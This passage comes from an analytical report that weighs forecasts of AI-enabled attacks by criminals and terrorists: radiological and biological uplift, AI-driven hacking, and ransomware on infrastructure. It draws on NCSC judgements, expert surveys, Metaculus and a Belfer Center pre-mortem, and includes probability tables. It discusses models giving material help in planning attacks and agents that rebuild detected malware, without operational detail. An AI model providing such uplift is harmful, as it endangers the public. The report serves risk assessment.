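Gupta and colleagues found that a pre-release Amazon model gave non-experts material help in planning radiological attacks. This could still be consistent with Anthropic's view that materials are the main obstacle. If an attacker has a 1% chance of getting the material, and AI raises the chance of a workable plan from 30% to 90%, the overall chance triples but is still only 0.9%. But the finding suggests that companies should keep testing for radiological help even though attackers need a controlled material.

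Forecasts with dates are rare for all three kinds of weapon. Bajema and Zarka look five to ten years ahead but do not say when AI might reach any particular capability threshold. Companies publish regular test scores for biology and hacking, which gives forecasters a trend to extend, but no comparable public series exists for radiological or nuclear weapons. Biology also got attention first. When Anthropic introduced its CBRN safeguards in 2025, it focused its early tests on biological weapons, later citing the possible consequences. Where materials are the main obstacle, a forecast would have to predict thefts, smuggling and controls as well as progress in AI.

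### Why hacking has fewer barriers

A hacker doesn't need controlled materials or a laboratory. An agent can try an approach and, if it fails, try another within minutes at little cost, and the attacker can run the same process against many targets. A failed attempt rarely uses up anything valuable or injures the attacker.

Intent to carry out cyberattacks is also much more common, because they can be profitable. AI that makes these attacks cheaper gives existing criminals a reason to carry out more of them and may draw in people who previously lacked the skill.

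Defenders can also use the same tools to find and repair weaknesses, as the organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview did. Customers around the world can install a software update within hours of its release, whereas a new vaccine takes months at best. Anthropic says it treats biological and chemical attacks as a priority partly because there are no similarly robust defences against them.

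When attackers and defenders have equally good AI tools, which side benefits more depends on how good the tools are and how quickly people install updates. Imagine a program with 100 flaws. Attackers' AI finds a share *p* of them, and defenders' AI independently finds the same share and fixes them before an attack. Attackers can then use 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) flaws against an organisation that installs every update, and 100 × *p* against one that installs none.

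| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if everyone updates | Average if 60% of organisations update |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 35 |
| 90% | 9 | 41 |

As AI gets better, the danger rises at first and then falls if everyone updates, but it keeps rising if many organisations do not. The attacks of autumn 2026 looked more like the second case, since they mostly exploited familiar weaknesses that the victims could have fixed.

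Besides repairing flaws, defenders have long slowed hackers down by learning to recognise their malicious programs, which forces the hackers to spend time writing new ones. According to Anthropic, agents that automatically rebuild detected programs, as the Russian espionage group's did, could in principle shift that burden back to defenders.

Some obstacles remain even in hacking. Well-defended networks may have people watching for intruders. An agent can copy a company's files in an afternoon, but criminals still have to turn the stolen data into money without getting caught, and extortion fails if the company refuses to pay.

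## What do forecasters expect next?

The forecasts still open in December 2026 have deadlines from the end of that month to 2050. British officials made several of the most specific ones about hacking. The NCSC thinks it "highly likely" that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028 (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). Malware is malicious software, and ransomware is the kind that locks up a victim's data until the victim pays. The agency's own announcement, *Cyber chief* (NCSC, 2026), gives a timeframe of "within two years" for AI-powered attacks on infrastructure. Richard Horne, the agency's head, also warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

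In an earlier, broader forecast, the NCSC said attackers would likely use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The Five Eyes said on 22 June 2026 that "the timeline is not years, it is months", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026).

Other forecasts come from surveys, interviews and individual researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, conducted in May and June 2026. Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, draws on interviews with 21 specialists in AI and biology. The Metaculus question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* collects probabilities from the forecasting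 website's users. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, ends with nine falsifiable predictions.

| Forecaster and method | Claim | Deadline | Chance | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting AI Futures, one person's judgement | AI can help experts develop new biological weapons | Late 2026 | 50% (median date) | Tests showing that the ability came much later |
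| Five Eyes, intelligence | AI transforms hacking and defence | "Months" from June 2026 | None given | Little change by mid-2027, though the alliance named no measure |
| NCSC's chief executive, intelligence | An unprecedented rise in cyber incidents | "Coming months" from November 2026 | "Real prospect" | Incident counts for the year to August 2027 that rise no faster than before |
| Dean, trend plus faster AI research | The best AI has a hacking horizon of 24 hours | April 2027 | Central estimate | A much shorter horizon on suitable tests |
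| NCSC, intelligence | Open-weight models gain hacking abilities like those of the newest closed models | During 2027 | None given | No such open model by the end of 2027 |
| NCSC, intelligence | AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British infrastructure | 2028 | 80–90% | No such attack by the end of 2028 |
| Parry and colleagues' panel, survey | A human-caused outbreak that kills over 100,000 or costs $1 trillion | During 2028 | 0.2% | One outbreak would count heavily against it |
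| Teran, interviews | AI runs biological workflows as well as human experts or better | Late 2027 to late 2030 | "Likely" | Experts still clearly better at the end of 2030 |
| Metaculus, crowd forecast from January 2025 | An AI malfunction kills 100 people or does $1 billion of damage | Before 2032 | 80% | No such event by the end of 2031 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, survey of experts | An AI-driven event kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | End of 2050 | 62% | No such event by the end of 2050 |
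| Belfer Center, review of evidence | Nine claims about how the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack may happen | None | – | A first attack that happens differently |

The NCSC's 2025 judgement that fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely also remains open, as do Parry and colleagues' forecasts for repeat laboratory trials.

### What the NCSC has committed itself to

The phrase "by 2028" could mean by the start or the end of the year, the same ambiguity as in the NCSC's earlier assessment "to 2027". "Within two years" of a November 2026 announcement points to the end. The choice also affects the probability. If the chance of an attack by the end of 2028 is 85% and the risk is the same every month, the monthly risk is about 7% and the chance by the start of 2028 is only 64%. On the NCSC's scale, an analyst with the same beliefs would have to write "likely" for the start of the year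 instead of "highly likely".

"AI-powered malware" is also vague. If it includes any malicious program written with AI's help, the forecast can hardly fail, because two-thirds of the accounts Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse had used AI to write such programs. A narrower definition, limited to programs that consult an AI model while running and change their behaviour accordingly, would make the forecast much harder to meet, but investigators would have to work out what the program had been doing from the remains of an attack.

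Even so, of the official forecasts, this one bears most directly on non-state actors, because ransomware is largely a criminal business. *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the NCSC expects both criminals and states to use more AI. A companion forecast, also rated "highly likely", is that China, Russia and other states will "routinely use AI cyber" by 2028, but it concerns only governments.

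Horne gave no number for the "unprecedented rise", but the NCSC has published a baseline. According to Constantin, its incident team received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to 31 August 2026, helped with 337 and rated 80 as nationally significant. The next set of figures will show whether these numbers have risen sharply.

The rise may already have been under way when Horne spoke. According to Martin, officials said on 3 November that software makers were fixing far more flaws than before but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September. The agency either received the evidence late or took time to recognise it, so the warning about the coming months partly described what had already happened over the previous two months.

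### Fifty deaths or $100 billion

The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Assuming such an event does happen, experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would happen by 2035.

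Multiplying the two answers gives a rough forecast for the near future. For experts, it is 0.62 × 0.25, or about 16%, by 2031, and 31% by 2035. The superforecasters' figures are 18% and 35%. (Medians do not multiply exactly, so these could be a few points out.)

Only part of that risk comes from criminals or terrorists. Respondents most often expected the event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They ranked deliberate weaponisation of AI lower, alongside transport accidents. States carry out many of the attacks on infrastructure, so the chance of a major event caused by a non-state actor must be well below 16%, though the survey provides no separate estimate.

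Metaculus users gave an 80% chance for a similar period, five times as high. Their question covered malfunctions but not misuse and set a higher threshold for deaths, at 100, both of which should make the event less likely. But its damage threshold was $1 billion, a hundredth of the Institute's, which probably explains the difference. For comparison, the 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover dented British economic growth and cost the company just over $260 million directly. All malicious hacking costs British organisations almost $20 billion a year, ABC News reports, so one event at the Institute's $100 billion threshold would equal about five years of those costs.

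Experts also gave separate forecasts for two scenarios: one where AI progresses slowly and is still a capable assistant in 2030, and one where it progresses rapidly and by then matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks. They put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% in the slow scenario and 5% in the rapid one. For 2030, the figures were 0.08% and 1%. These estimates cover every way AI might cause such a catastrophe, not just misuse. Disagreement about AI progress could explain much of the disagreement about harm, since the same experts gave estimates about five to twelve times higher for the rapid scenario.

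### Biology over the next few years

Teran set out to describe the next three years, but the later of the report's two forecast periods extends to five years. The earlier period ends in about mid-2027, counting from the interviews in late 2025. By then, Teran expects agents to be much better at using biological software and processing data, and laboratories to be more automated. Agents that design new proteins or organisms "may be less developed". An update in spring 2026 found "steady, incremental progress", which fits this forecast but would also fit many others.

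Teran thinks that between late 2027 and late 2030, AI will likely design experiments and run them through automated laboratories at least as well as experts do. Models would still poorly handle biology unlike anything in their training data, which would limit progress.

Although none of this is a forecast of attacks, automated laboratories could make other forecasts less reliable, because estimates of novice uplift assume that the novice does the physical work. If a customer could send instructions to a laboratory with no staff, a lack of practical skill would no longer be an obstacle. Teran points out that such a laboratory would also have no trained scientist to notice a dangerous-looking order. For now, even advanced automated laboratories usually need a person to help, and Teran suggests only that research without people "may" be possible within a decade. The owners could also screen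 their customers, so misusing such a laboratory would depend on access as much as on ability.

Forecasting AI Futures gives dates for weapons specifically, with a median of late 2025 for AI that could help novices acquire and use biological weapons. Anthropic thought in April 2026 that a model had probably reached its threshold for known weapons, so by the company's judgement the forecast was at most a few months early. The next date, for AI that helps experts develop new weapons, is late 2026. In November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its expert threshold, which suggests that this date will prove too early, although a model could help experts without reaching that demanding threshold. A median leaves a 50% chance that the event comes later, so one miss would not show poor calibration.

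The companies' own statements do not give a better date. Anthropic is finding it harder to rule out that its models have reached its expert threshold, which is a warning sign that the threshold may be near but does not show when models might reach it. Three of OpenAI's four biology tests for the Critical level are too new to show a trend.

### Predictions about how, not when

In the Belfer Center paper, Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee and their co-authors conduct a pre-mortem of a major terrorist attack that uses AI, whether by hacking or with a biological or chemical weapon. They assume the attack has already happened and work backwards to find out why. They look at mistakes that AI developers, distributors and governments might make over a model's life, and predict how the first such attack may occur.

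This avoids the worst problem with dated forecasts of rare attacks, which is that years of waiting produce almost no evidence. A single attack would test all nine predictions. But nobody can score them unless an attack happens and people agree that it was "major" and that AI "enabled" it.

A good score would also mean little if the predictions were easy. If each of the nine had a 50% chance of coming true by luck, and they were independent, a forecaster with no insight would get 4.5 right on average, and at least eight right only 2% of the time. But they are unlikely to be independent, because one event decides all nine. For example, an attack by a lone individual using an open-weight model would confirm or refute several predictions at once. It would help if outsiders estimated each prediction's likelihood before any attack happens, so that surprising predictions earn more credit if they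 come true.

The first major attack could also fall outside the paper's scope. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should give conventional threats similar weight to CBRN ones and hire terrorism experts to assess them. A terrorist shooting planned with a chatbot, for example, would not fulfil any forecast in the table that is limited to hacking, biology or chemistry.

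### What the disagreement is about

Forecasters of hacking mostly agree about what AI can do but disagree about whether defenders will have the advantage. The NCSC believes that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own the network, can change it and can decide what behaviour is acceptable on it. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey who expected high losses argued that old systems and human error put defenders at a lasting disadvantage.

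The two positions differ less than they seem to, because the NCSC adds that the advantage "is not a given" and depends on investment. According to Martin, Britain has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents, and £70 million to a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses across the economy. By Constantin's figure, malicious hacking costs British organisations more than 100 times that total each year. The spending might still do a lot of good, because finding a flaw has become cheap. But a single successful attack anywhere in the country's critical infrastructure would fulfil the ransomware forecast, so defences would have to be nearly perfect to prove it wrong.

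Specialists still disagree about how capable AI is in biology. Some of the people Teran interviewed think "we have all the data points we need" and lack only an AI clever enough to connect them. Others think the data is too messy and incomplete for major advances. Some call Evo, a model trained on DNA, revolutionary, while others find it underwhelming. Evo's developers used it to design 302 versions of a virus that infects bacteria, and 16 of them (about 5%) were viable. That rate is impressive for a model that generates whole genomes, but it is far from dependable design.

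Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The experts' median chance was 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Those who expected a restriction early pointed to Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos as a sign that AI systems already had dangerous abilities. Those who expected one late thought that voluntary restraint would make government action less necessary. In June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models. This did not count as restricting an initial release because the company had already released them.

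Such restrictions would probably delay non-state actors less than the date suggests, because the question covers three Western governments, while Chinese companies publish the leading open-weight models. Developers can also copy specialised biological tools quickly. According to Teran, an open-source rival appeared six months after AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins and other molecules. Teran writes that the rival performs comparably and took a quarter of the computing power to train.

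Forecasters disagree about terrorism mainly over intent. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects extremists to use AI opportunistically, especially for propaganda and recruitment, with results that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) expects a "meaningful increase in expected harm" from catastrophic terrorism, as agents shorten the time an attack takes and link its stages. It rates AI helping terrorists coordinate with each other as only a "realistic possibility", with low confidence.

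Both forecasts could be right. If AI helps 1,000 extremists make better propaganda and helps one of them cause an epidemic, the number of cases of misuse would support the first view and the number of deaths would support the second. Neither work sets a date for its forecast, so it may be a long time before anyone can tell whether either was right.

### Should all the dates move earlier?

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was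 more bullish than most, but he had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of the year, and they reached 94% by September.

For abilities that a computer can test, the record in biology and hacking supports moving the remaining forecasts earlier, but not all by the same factor. The wait that experts expected before a model matched a top virology team was at least 18 times too long. The faster of AISI's two trends implied a wait for eight-hour hacking tasks that was only about three times too long.

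The correction already fails for novices' laboratory work, where forecasters expected too much of AI. Todd's examples concern what models can do and what customers will pay for, which are weak evidence of how well a beginner will handle living cells.

It is even less suitable for rare attacks, because most of the wait for one comes after the ability arrives. Righetti's central estimates of the yearly chance of a lone-wolf epidemic are 0.15% without AI coaching and 1.0% with it. At those rates, the chance of at least one such epidemic from 2027 through 2035 would be 5.5% if the coaching became available at the start of 2031, and 8.6% if it became available four years earlier. That increase is worth preventing, but an epidemic would be unlikely in either case. Many criminal hackers, by contrast, are ready to use whatever works. If they adopted a new ability within two months on average, a four-year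 error in forecasting the ability would lead to a four-year error in forecasting the attacks.

Past forecasts of terrorism with weapons of mass destruction tended to overstate the threat. Bergen (2026), in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, calls their history one of "hype", though the title also refers to "the possibility of a dystopian future". The American government was highly alarmed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and there was some evidence of intent to use such weapons. In May 2003 a militant Saudi cleric issued a religious ruling that approved their use against large numbers of American civilians. The mass-casualty attack that officials feared did not follow. Predicting an earlier attack would have made the forecasts less accurate.

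A more recent forecast of harm also seems to have been too early. The 2025 State of AI Report predicted that an AI-related security incident would lead NATO or the United Nations to convene urgently. That had not happened by July 2026, three months before the prediction was due to be graded.

Cybercrime is also a harm, but it happens often enough to show a trend. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, about 27% a year. The last column of the table extends that growth, and the other columns give the median forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts.

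| Year | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid | If losses keep growing at 27% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $27 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $43 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $87 billion |

Extending the trend to 2031 gives higher losses than the experts expect even in a scenario where AI matches the best human workers. The experts may have good reasons for their lower figures, since three years is a short period to extrapolate from and losses cannot double every three years forever. But in the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median forecast did no better than extending current trends, so the experts' figures may well be too low. Rising losses would not by themselves show that agents were breaking into more networks, because much of the money goes to fraudsters who deceive people, and respondents expected AI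 to make such deception easier.

Adjusting this survey's dates for past forecasting errors could also correct the same error twice, because the experts answered after Claude Mythos Preview had exceeded both of AISI's trends and may already have moved their dates. Forecasters do respond to surprises, sometimes too strongly, as Parry and colleagues' panel may have done after the laboratory trial.

The case for an earlier date is therefore strongest for open-weight hacking models, which the NCSC expects during 2027. Adding the measured lag to GPT-6 Astra's release date points to the first four months of that year. In Teran's forecast of expert-level biological work, the early end of the range seems more plausible for work done on a computer than for work that needs robots. Higher-than-expected model scores on written tests are little reason to raise the 0.2% estimate for a major outbreak in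 2028. A laboratory trial in which AI clearly helped people do the work would be a much better reason.
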